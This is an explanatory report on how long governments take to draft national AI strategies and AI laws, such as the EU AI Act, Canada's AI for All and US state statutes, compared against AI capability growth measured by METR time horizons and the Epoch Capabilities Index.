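# How long governments take to write AI strategies and laws, and whether the results stay current

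## How can the delay in AI policy be measured against the pace of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the plans, laws, orders and technical rules that governments use to promote and regulate AI. Most of it is recent. Canada announced what most accounts treat as the first national AI strategy in March 2017, and the European Union adopted its AI Act, the first broad AI statute in any large jurisdiction, in May 2024. Officials need months to write a strategy and often years to write a law. AI systems change during that time, so a document can be out of date by the day it appears.

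Judging how serious the delay is requires measuring how long a policy took to write and how much AI changed in that time. Both are hard to measure because a law has several possible start and end dates, and researchers have no agreed unit of AI capability.

### The instruments

"Policy" covers documents with very different legal force, which go out of date in different ways and take different amounts of work to update.

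| Instrument | Who writes it | Legal force | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | A ministry or the head of government's office | Usually none; it sets goals, spending and institutions | A new government decision |
| Statute | A legislature | Binds everyone within its scope | Another vote of the legislature |
| Executive order | A president | Binds government agencies; reaches private firms only through powers that already exist in law | A new order, within a day if the president wishes |
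| Delegated act | An executive body, under a power the legislature gave it | Binds, within limits the legislature set | A new act, to which the legislature can usually object |
| Standard | A technical standards body, largely experts from industry | Voluntary, unless a law gives it effect | Agreement among the body's members |
| Voluntary code | Companies, governments or both | None beyond the signatories' promises | Agreement among those who run it |

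The EU's AI Act involves most of these at once. It is a statute that sets a training compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs in training a model). Above that threshold, the law presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one able to do many different tasks, carries systemic risk, and its maker has extra duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the threshold by delegated act. European standards bodies write the harmonised standards that firms can follow to show they comply, and the makers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Somebody who asks how long the EU took to regulate AI could mean the time taken to produce any of these.

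Comparisons of drafting time across types of instrument need care. An EU statute takes longer than an executive order partly because it needs a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of 27 national governments, while an executive order needs one signature.

### Four dates

A legally binding instrument has at least four dates. The first official step is the earliest public act that starts the work, whether a mandate, a consultation or a bill. Adoption is the formal decision that fixes the text. Entry into force is the day the text becomes law. Application is the day a particular rule starts to bind, and one law can have several such days. Drafting time runs from the first official step to adoption. A strategy usually has only those two dates because it is not binding.

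The AI Act shows how much the choice matters. The Commission opened a consultation on a white paper about AI on 19 February 2020 and proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote, gave final approval on 21 May 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, its prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. In completed months:

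| Counting from | To adoption | To entry into force | To the first prohibitions | To the general-purpose model rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White paper, February 2020 | 51 | 53 | 59 | 65 |
| Proposed law, April 2021 | 37 | 39 | 45 | 51 |

So the same law took either 37 or 65 months, and both figures are correct. The white paper is the earlier official step, but the proposal is the first text of the law itself, and it has the advantage that nearly every legislature produces an equivalent. July 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation as a candidate for president of the Commission, is a poor starting point because no official had yet begun work.

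Another approach is to count from the release of an AI product. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Council approved the AI Act less than 18 months later. Negotiators already had a bill when ChatGPT appeared and added rules for general-purpose models to it, so this count makes the EU look quicker than it was. It measures how fast legislators reacted to a product, but shows little about how long they worked on the law or how much AI changed during that time.

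### The pacing problem

Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. The American sociologist William Ogburn described an early form of the idea in *Social Change* (1922), writing of a "cultural lag" in which customs and institutions trail behind material inventions. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave a reason the lag is hard to close. Governments can steer a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are plain, firms and users depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, brought the phrase "pacing problem" into wider use.

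Comparing the speed of policy with the speed of AI can mislead, because plenty of technical change causes no problem for the law. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, separates the problems that a new technology can cause. It can create a need for new rules, make it uncertain how old rules apply, cause old rules to cover too much or too little, or leave them with no purpose. Measuring speed therefore has to be combined with a separate test of whether the change caused any of these problems in the document.

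### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it lacks reliable human times it falls back on estimates. It then has an AI agent, a model connected to tools, attempt each task six times. Once it has results on over a hundred tasks, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

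p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls away as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. At t = h the chance of success is exactly one half. Reading the same curve at p = 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, which is shorter.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An AI also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

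The trend in horizons is more useful for policy comparisons than any single horizon. In January, METR (2026) reported that horizons had doubled every six to seven months over the long run, based on models going back to 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported faster progress in November, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. It estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

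Simple arithmetic supports a figure close to that. In its January note, METR mentioned a roughly sixfold rise over nine months, or one doubling every 3.5 months. The rise from one hour to 27 hours in the 20 months to November 2026 gives a doubling time of about 4.2 months, although the tasks at the start and end of that period differ. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, which fits the recent part of the line better than the whole line.

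The horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that shifts all the points together does not change the slope. The doubling time could still change if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that the check did not cover. The public data do not show whether they did.

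Some doublings are also easier to achieve than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

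METR's tasks also leave out some kinds of work, since they are mostly self-contained software tasks with clear success criteria. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, the horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The November update added tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

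*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those measured inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, a doubling time of 3.6 months overstates the pace of change in ordinary work. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend, so the METR figure remains the better measure, though it is based on software tasks.

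### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure of AI progress helps show how much the answer depends on the first measure. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together, so that success on hard benchmarks counts for more. The combined scale makes it possible to compare AI models over periods long enough for individual benchmarks to become too easy.

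Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score means nothing on its own, but a ten-point difference should represent the same advance anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models not trained to reason this way improved by 6 points a year.

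When Epoch launched the index, about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is slower than METR's latest figure but much faster than its long-run one. The comparison is rough because the conversion may well have changed since the launch.

The index also shows that AI can advance much more during one drafting period than during another of the same length. The leading score rose by less than four points in the 15 months between GPT-4's release in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in June 2024 (130), a period that includes the last and busiest part of the AI Act's negotiation. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and 15 months later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174, which was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted, according to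 Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That gain of 24 points is about six times the first. GPT-4's score has a wide margin of error (120.8 to 130.1), but not wide enough to account for the difference.

Epoch's index also leaves out a good deal. Developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores, and a model that excels in one narrow field may score low overall. Epoch AI has cautioned that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train on the results. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for employees.

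### From months to doublings

With a drafting time and a doubling time in hand, the comparison takes two steps:

doublings = drafting months / doubling time in months

growth = 2^doublings

The EU AI Act entered into force 39 months after the Commission proposed it. Most of METR's long-run trend falls in those years, so its earlier estimate of 7 months is the right doubling time to use. At that rate, the longest software task that AI could complete half the time doubled 5.6 times (39 ÷ 7) while the EU wrote the law, growing about 48-fold (2^5.6). If a government finishes a strategy in 8 months, the late-2026 doubling time of 3.6 months gives 2.2 doublings, or growth of about 4.7-fold.

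| Drafting time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.1 doublings, 2.2-fold | 2.2 doublings, 4.7-fold |
| 39 months | 5.6 doublings, 48-fold | 10.8 doublings, about 1,800-fold |

The bottom right figure is an unreliable projection for a law started now. Multiplying a 27-hour horizon by 1,800 gives about 49,000 hours, more than twenty years of full-time work. METR has warned that horizons of months or years are hard to interpret, because its tasks are self-contained and most human projects of that length involve other people.

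Long drafting times also magnify any error in the doubling time. If the 7-month estimate is off by 10% either way, the 48-fold growth for the AI Act could be anywhere from 33-fold to 73-fold. For the 8-month strategy, the same error changes the growth from 4.7-fold only to between 4.1-fold and 5.5-fold. The choice of dates has a similar effect. Counting the AI Act from its white paper to its adoption, 51 months, raises the growth to about 156-fold, while counting from the proposal to adoption lowers it to 39-fold.

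The 48-fold growth in AI time horizons between 2021 and 2024 does not measure how much more outdated the AI Act became, partly because doublings do not all represent the same gain in ability. Extending METR's long-run trend backwards from one hour in March 2025 suggests that horizons grew from around half a minute to a little under half an hour while the EU was legislating. On that estimate, nearly four of the 5.6 doublings fall in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. Even a true doubling has no fixed practical effect. METR observed that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate, since the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

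The larger reason is that some provisions depend on the state of AI much more than others. A ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour does not depend on how long a programming task a model can finish. Better models do not make a fund for university computing useless, although it may turn out to be too small. Other provisions go out of date more easily. A compute threshold can stop picking out the models it was meant for, and a list of regulated uses can miss a product that did not exist when officials wrote the list. A document can stay current through several doublings in capability and then go out of date because of a single new kind of product. Growth in capability measures how much opportunity a text had to go out of date, though it is debatable whether law should be measured against it at all. Finding out whether a text did go out of date requires comparing it with conditions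 on the day it appeared.

### Three tests for an outdated document

A document counts as outdated on publication if it fails at least one of these tests:

1. Omission: it leaves out a class of AI already in wide use.
2. Overtaken figure: it relies on a number or deadline that events have already overtaken.
3. Early revision: the government amends, postpones or replaces it within twelve months, for reasons of technology or readiness.

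The omission test covers only products that large numbers of people or firms already use. It excludes research prototypes because no government can be expected to cover everything in a laboratory. A text can pass without naming a technology if a general definition brings that technology within its rules or plans. The AI Act proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models and did not need one to pass at that date. If the EU had adopted the same text unchanged in May 2024, the text would have failed because ChatGPT had been available for nearly 18 months.

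A figure counts as overtaken if it can no longer serve its purpose on the day the document is adopted. A threshold meant to catch a handful of the largest models is overtaken if dozens already exceed it. A start date for duties that rest on technical standards is overtaken if the standards bodies have already said they cannot finish in time. A figure that becomes outdated two years later does not count, because the test applies only to the document as adopted.

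Early revision needs more judgement, because governments change policies for many reasons. "Readiness" covers the standards, official guidance, supervisory authorities and company compliance systems that a rule depends on in practice. Purely political reversals should be counted separately. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, as the Republican platform had promised. AI had advanced a great deal in the meantime, but the election explains the revocation. The order had also lasted more than twelve months, so it would have passed this test anyway. A faster change of government could produce a similar reversal within twelve months, and counting it would wrongly treat a political decision as a failure to keep up with AI.

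Governments often have mixed motives for amending a law. A government under pressure from industry may find it convenient to cite late standards, even if the standards really are late. The official reasons are a natural starting point for classifying an amendment, but if the record supports both explanations, the amendment is best classified as "uncertain".

The early revision test can also penalize diligent governments. A government fails if it corrects a mistake within ten months but passes if it leaves the same mistake in place for years. The other two tests partly offset this weakness because they depend only on the text and the state of AI on the day of adoption. A pass on early revision is also provisional until twelve months after adoption, which is still the case for anything adopted after early December 2025.

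## How long do national AI strategies take to write?

A government can publish a national AI strategy as soon as its ministers agree on the text. Eight of the twelve strategies in the sample have usable dates. Those eight took between 5 and about 26 months to write, with a median of 7.

Drafting time here means the number of completed months until the government formally approved the strategy or, if there was no formal approval, published it. Canada's latest strategy, *AI for All*, took eight months. The government launched a task force to advise on it on 26 September 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Government issued order establishing Artificial Intelligence Strategy Task Force*) and published the strategy on 4 June 2026 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

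| Strategy | First official step | Publication or approval | Months | Official record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan | 26 July 2024, ministry commissions an outside adviser | 13 January 2025 | 5 | Ministry announcement; the plan |
| US AI Action Plan | 23 January 2025, president orders a plan | 23 July 2025 | 6 | Executive Order 14179; the plan |
| UK National AI Strategy | 12 March 2021, minister announces a strategy | 22 September 2021 | 6 | Ministry announcement; the strategy |
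| Japan's AI Basic Plan | 28 May 2025, parliament passes a law requiring a plan | 23 December 2025 | 6 | AI Promotion Act; cabinet decision |
| Canada's *AI for All* | 26 September 2025, government launches a task force | 4 June 2026 | 8 | Digital Policy Alert; Prime Minister of Canada |
| Brazil's AI strategy | 12 December 2019, ministry opens a consultation | 6 April 2021 | 15 | Consultation notice; ministerial order 4,617 |
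| Hungary's AI strategy | 9 October 2018, ministry founds an AI Coalition (uncertain) | 9 September 2020 | 23 | Government resolution 1573/2020 |
| Pakistan's AI policy | May 2023, ministry releases a draft (day uncertain) | 30 July 2025 | About 26 | Consultation draft; cabinet approval |
| Norway's AI strategy | Not established | 14 January 2020 | – | The strategy |
| Singapore's second strategy | Not established | 4 December 2023 | – | The strategy |
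| Kenya's AI strategy | Not established | March 2025 | – | The strategy |
| Nigeria's AI strategy | August 2023, ministry calls on researchers for help (uncertain) | Draft in August 2024; final approval not established | – | The draft |

The start date of a national AI strategy can be hard to find. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, Kenya's government held interviews, focus groups and town halls and ran online surveys before it launched its strategy. It also drew on an earlier assessment of the country's readiness for AI, which used a method from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. The work could have begun with any of these steps. The end date can be hard to find too. Nigeria's ministry released a draft strategy, but the date of final approval is unclear.

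The median for all twelve strategies would be 6 months if the four without start dates all took less time than the quickest dated one, and 19 months if they all took longer than Pakistan's. The true median may well be above 7 months, because a government that expects to finish quickly has more reason to announce when it starts.

The choice of starting point matters less for strategies than for laws. Japan's ministers first met as an AI headquarters on 12 September 2025, and counting from that meeting would halve Japan's figure to three months. The UK's advisory AI Council called for a strategy in January 2021, and counting from then would raise the UK's figure from six months to eight. Both countries stay in the faster group whichever starting point is used.

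All five strategies in that group came from governments that had published AI plans before, while the three slow ones were each the country's first. A government writing its first strategy has to decide which ministry leads and what the document is for, and later versions can reuse those decisions. With eight cases, this is only a plausible explanation, and Hungary's count starts with the founding of an advisory body that also had other work.

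### Drafting time in doublings

METR's long-run trend of one doubling about every 7 months covers the 15 months Brazil took to write its strategy. The more recent doubling time of 4.2 months fits the American and Canadian strategies better.

| Strategy | Months | Doubling time | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | 6 | 4.2 months | 1.4 | 2.7-fold |
| Canada's *AI for All* | 8 | 4.2 months | 1.9 | 3.7-fold |
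| Brazil's AI strategy | 15 | 7 months | 2.1 | 4.4-fold |

Canada took about half as long as Brazil to write its strategy, yet the length of software tasks that AI models could complete grew by nearly as large a factor in that time. The practical difference is probably larger than the table suggests. Extending the long-run trend backwards suggests that models could complete tasks of a few seconds when Brazil began and about half a minute when it finished. When Canada began, models could already complete tasks of about two hours.

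### The US plan: a deadline met

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term. The order gave his science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser 180 days to submit an AI action plan to him.

The White House science office took public comments from 6 February to 15 March and received more than 10,000. That left a little over four months to read them and to draft and agree the text. The 180-day deadline for giving the plan to the president was 22 July. The White House published the plan on 23 July, but that does not mean officials missed the deadline, which did not apply to publication.

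The officials could work quickly because a small group in the White House controlled the draft and needed no vote in Congress or agreement from coalition partners. The president had also publicly set a deadline. But many of the plan's more than 90 actions for federal agencies are instructions to start work, such as revising guidance or asking companies which rules hold back AI, so some of the policy work came after publication. Other parts took effect at once, because Trump signed three more orders the same day, covering permits for data centres, exports of American AI and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy.

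### Canada's strategy: a short consultation and a long wait

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told a conference in Montreal on 24 September 2025 that a "refreshed" strategy would appear before the end of the year, "almost two years ahead of schedule", according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, data protection bill* (2025). He said that Canada could not wait.

The first stage, which Solomon called a "focused sprint", went to plan. The innovation department, ISED, ran a public consultation from 1 to 31 October and heard from more than 11,000 people. The task force's 28 members submitted 32 reports.

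On 3 December Solomon told a parliamentary committee that the strategy would be delayed until the new year but gave no reason, according to Global News' *Ottawa’s ‘refreshed’ AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025). The government released its consultation findings in February 2026, then missed a second target, the end of March. Hemmadi (2026), in *New AI strategy is ‘ready to go’ but delayed by world events*, reported that Solomon blamed other issues and parliamentary business, and that the government was still open to adding new measures. On 4 May, half a year after the consultation closed, Solomon said the strategy would come "very soon", according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Delayed federal AI strategy coming soon, says minister*. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it a month later.

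The task force and the consultation took five of the 36 weeks. For the last nine weeks, the strategy was, in the minister's view, ready to publish.

The political debate changed during the wait. The government first stressed AI adoption, and critics thought its advisers leaned too far towards industry. Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* describes a later shift in public concern towards safety and social effects. In May Solomon said the strategy would consider AI's impact on the labour market. The delay gave the government a chance to respond to these concerns, though the public record does not show which passages changed as a result.

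The extra months did not produce the detail that critics wanted. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reports that the Conservatives, an opposition party with its own reasons to find fault, and independent experts called the 50-page document "very short on details". In *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy*, Canadian Press reporter Baxter (2026) similarly described a high-level document that was "light on timelines and details".

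Parts of the strategy are quite specific. The Prime Minister of Canada set targets of 250,000 new AI-related jobs within five years and a rise in AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. The gaps are mostly in law. Geist (2026), in *AI for All, Details to Follow*, approved of the support for open-source AI and thought it was justifiable to drop an EU-style AI act. But Geist called the result "AI Strategy 1.0" and objected that the government had put off many of the hard choices. It planned no AI-specific regulation, relied on privacy and online safety bills it had not yet introduced, and did not propose to make companies disclose which works they had used to train their models.

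Rieger (2026) pointed out in *Is Canada's AI strategy a plan of action?* that, four days after the strategy's launch, the government had neither introduced nor outlined the promised privacy law. Taylor Owen, a member of the task force, argued that putting substantive protections in the strategy itself would have shown Canadians that their safety and rights were central to the country's AI plans.

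These gaps are more likely to exist because ministers had not yet decided what the bills would contain than because the consultation was short. Officials had seven more months after the consultation to fill them. Drafting has also continued in a sense, since in October 2026 Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which ISED expects to inform the "continued evolution" of the strategy.

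### Where the time goes

Public consultation took up a small part of the total time in the three cases where its dates are clear. In Brazil it lasted 81 of 481 days, or 17%. In Canada it was 14%, counting from the launch of the task force to the end of October. In the United States, comments closed 28% of the way through.

These shares leave out the time spent reading the responses. Canada released its findings in February, more than halfway through the eight months, so consultation accounts for most of the delay if officials could not settle the text before then. But they probably did not wait for the findings, because Solomon was still promising a strategy by the end of the year while the responses were coming in. The department must have expected to read and write at the same time.

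Agreement between ministries is harder to measure because it happens in private. The *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) from EUROSAI, the association of Europe's national audit offices, gives an idea of how many ministries have a stake. Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve of these offices, led by Israel's, used a shared list of questions to examine how well their governments had prepared for AI. Ministries of economic development and of education each helped carry out AI strategy in six of the twelve countries. Ministries of defence and of innovation each did so in five countries, and health, justice, labour and finance ministries each did so in two.

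The auditors asked who carries out the strategies, but not who drafted them or how long that took. A ministry that will have to do the work still has good reason to negotiate over the text. Funding probably gives ministries more to negotiate, because fewer than half of the countries reported a clearly defined AI budget, and others spread the spending across digital or sectoral budgets, where several ministries may have to agree to it.

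Cabinet approval can hold up a finished document. Hungary's strategy is dated May 2020, but the government adopted it in September. Lithuanian officials drafted a strategy in 2019, but according to the EUROSAI audit, the government did not approve it and it never became a planning document. Of the other eleven countries in the audit, six had approved a dedicated AI strategy and Albania was still drafting one. Latvia, North Macedonia and Slovakia had put their AI goals into broader digital strategies, and Israel was working through a standalone initiative. Using an existing digital strategy avoids a separate round of approval, but the auditors warned that it may give too little attention to problems specific to AI.

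Elections can speed up a strategy or interrupt it. The UK's Labour Party won power on 4 July 2024 and commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan 22 days later. Trump issued his order even sooner after taking office. In both cases a new government wanted its own plan and had no unfinished draft to defend. Pakistan's ministry released its draft three months before a caretaker government took over in August 2023. An elected government returned in March 2024, and its cabinet approved the policy 16 months later. The caretaker period accounts for only about seven of the 26 months between draft and approval.

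The UK plan also shows one way to shorten the process. An outside adviser, the technology investor Matt Clifford, wrote the recommendations, and the government published its response on the same day as the plan. Ministries had to agree on responses to 50 recommendations, but did not have to draft a common text from scratch.

### What comparative studies measure

Researchers have compared national AI strategies many times, mostly to find out what they contain. In one of the broadest studies, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), Faveri and Bhasin searched for strategies in 205 countries and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025. Another 30 were working on one, and the governments of five more had called for one. They counted only documents devoted to AI and addressed to a whole country, which excludes digital strategies like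 Latvia's.

Faveri and Bhasin then read 74 strategies available in English and recorded the goals, approaches and principles in each. Support for research appears in 71 and the ethical use of AI in 68, while only 23 include human rights among their goals and 15 include national security. These counts show which ideas governments share, but the dataset's only information on timing is the year of publication. It lists Kenya's strategy under 2025 and Nigeria's under 2024, the year of the Nigerian draft, and gives no start date for either. The earlier research that Faveri and Bhasin review also deals with content, and neither their study nor the EUROSAI audit measures drafting time.

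Their counts do allow a rough estimate of it. The number of countries with a strategy rose from 68 at the end of 2022 to 95 at the end of 2025, or nine a year. If countries start and finish at a steady rate, the average time spent on a strategy equals the number in progress divided by the number finished each year:

30 in progress / 9 finished a year = 3.3 years, or about 40 months

The eight dated strategies in the sample took an average of 12 months to write. If countries finish nine strategies a year, that average would mean about nine countries are writing one at any given time, but Faveri and Bhasin found 30.

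The estimate is crude. Countries do not start strategies at a steady rate, and a burst of recent starts would inflate the result. The 2022 count may also be based on a different definition of a strategy, and some of the 30 may have stalled for good, as Lithuania did. But the sample of published strategies looks fast partly because it leaves out governments that are still writing or have given up. Therefore, 7 months is a fair estimate for an experienced government that finishes its strategy, but probably far too short for a country starting its first.

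## How long do AI laws take from first draft to the day they bind?

Ten of the twelve laws and bills in the sample have passed. They took a median of 4.5 months from first published text to adoption, and 15 months from first text to the day their main or first duties applied. For the EU AI Act, the same periods were 37 and 45 months. These medians understate how long lawmaking takes, because most AI bills never pass.

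| Law or bill | First text | Adoption | Entry into force | Application, as first set | Months to adoption | Months to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 21 May 2024 | 1 August 2024 | In stages from 2 February 2025 | 37 | 45 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Same day | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 31 May 2024 (uncertain) | 26 December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Same day | 6 | 19 |
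| Japan's AI Promotion Act | 28 February 2025 | 28 May 2025 | 4 June 2025, in part | 1 September 2025, in full | 3 | 6 |
| Vietnam's AI law | About October 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 1 March 2026 | Same day; later for existing systems | About 2 | About 5 |
| Peru's Law 31814 | August 2022 (uncertain) | 5 July 2023 | 6 July 2023 | January 2026, through a regulation of September 2025 | About 10 | About 41 |
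| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Same day | 8 | 11 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Same day | 9 | 21 |
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | 10 April 2024 | 17 May 2024 | 17 May 2024 | 1 February 2026 (since postponed) | 1 | 21 |
| Utah's AI Policy Act | January 2024 (day uncertain) | 13 March 2024 | 1 May 2024 | Same day | 1 | 3 |
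| Canada's AIDA | 16 June 2022 | Never; died 6 January 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Brazil's Bill 2338 | 3 May 2023 | Senate only, 10 December 2024; final passage not established | – | – | – | – |

The first text is a bill or, in China and Vietnam, a draft that officials published for comment. In the American states, adoption means the governor's signature. The EU's own records support the dates in its row. The other rows are less certain, and the starting dates for South Korea, Vietnam, Peru and Utah could be off by some weeks.

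Strategies took a median of 7 months, usually counted from when somebody ordered the work. The count for a law starts later, when a text already exists, so comparing the two doesn't show that governments write laws faster than strategies.

Short legislative sessions explain some of the shortest times. Utah's legislature meets for 45 days a year and Colorado's for 120. Colorado's AI bill was introduced four weeks before the 2024 session closed and passed on the last day. Bills in either state have only weeks to pass, so many fail.

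The laws that passed quickly also tend to require less. Japan's act mostly directs the government to promote and study AI, and it has no penalties for companies. Peru's statute took longer, about 10 months, but it contains only a short list of principles and leaves the detailed rules to a later regulation. The government was supposed to write that regulation within 90 working days but took 26 months. The detailed rules did not apply until January 2026, about 41 months after the bill appeared.

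In several cases, laws took longer to take effect after adoption than they took to draft. Colorado spent one month on its bill and gave companies 20 months to prepare. South Korea and New York each allowed about a year. The delay gives companies time to build compliance systems and officials time to write guidance, but the text stays fixed while AI keeps changing.

### The EU AI Act from proposal to application

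The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council and the European Parliament then each had to settle a position before they could negotiate. The Council did so in December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024). The two sides reached a political agreement in December 2023, after adding rules for general-purpose models.

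Parliament and the Council spent almost 26 of the 37 months working out their own positions and less than six months negotiating with each other. The last five months were nominally a formality. National ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, two parliamentary committees on 13 February, and the full Parliament on 13 March. Lawyers and linguists then checked the text before the Council's final vote on 21 May.

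After adoption, the AI Act still had to be signed and published. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* dates the signature to 13 June and publication to 12 July. The Act entered into force 20 days later, on 1 August. In March, the Future of Privacy Forum had expected publication in May and the first prohibitions in December. The prohibitions started in February 2025, so these routine steps delayed them by about two months, with no further dispute over what the law should ban.

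Legislators had set the other application dates years apart. EU Monitor, a service that tracks EU legislation, lists the dates and deadlines in the Act as first enacted:

| Date | Rules that start to bind | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; staff knowledge of AI | 45 |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models; supervisory bodies; most penalties | 51 |
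| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 63 |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI built into regulated products; general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | 75 |
| 2 August 2030 | Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 111 |
| 31 December 2030 | AI in certain large EU databases, such as those used at borders | 116 |

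The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight practices that the law banned in February 2025, including social scoring and untargeted scraping of facial images. A ban is fairly easy to apply early because a company can comply by stopping the practice. The high-risk rules, which make up most of the Act, require documentation, testing and human oversight, and companies were expecting technical standards that would show how to meet these requirements. The rules were originally due to take effect more than five years after the Act was proposed, and the EU has since postponed them.

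### Was the AI Act slow for an EU law?

The AI Act took almost twice as long to pass as the average law under the EU's standard procedure. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the 415 laws that the EU completed under that procedure in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. They took an average of 20 months from proposal to signature, while the AI Act took 37.

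The overall average includes urgent laws, mainly for Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Those that passed at first reading took an average of 1.7 months. Without urgent laws, the overall average rises to 24 months.

The AI Act passed at first reading, meaning that Parliament and the Council agreed before either had to reconsider the other's formal position, so a better comparison is with other first-reading laws. Those took an average of 17 months, or 20 without the urgent ones. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found an average of 18 months for the previous term, so the pandemic does not explain the 17-month figure. Laws that needed a second reading took 39 months in both terms, and the AI Act took nearly that long without one.

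Even the 20-month average is a harsh benchmark for the AI Act, because it includes technical amendments to existing laws, which usually need less negotiation. The Act was a new law that applied across most of the economy and touched on policing, where national governments are reluctant to give up power. Comparing it with other broad digital laws would be fairer, but the average shows that EU procedure alone does not require three years.

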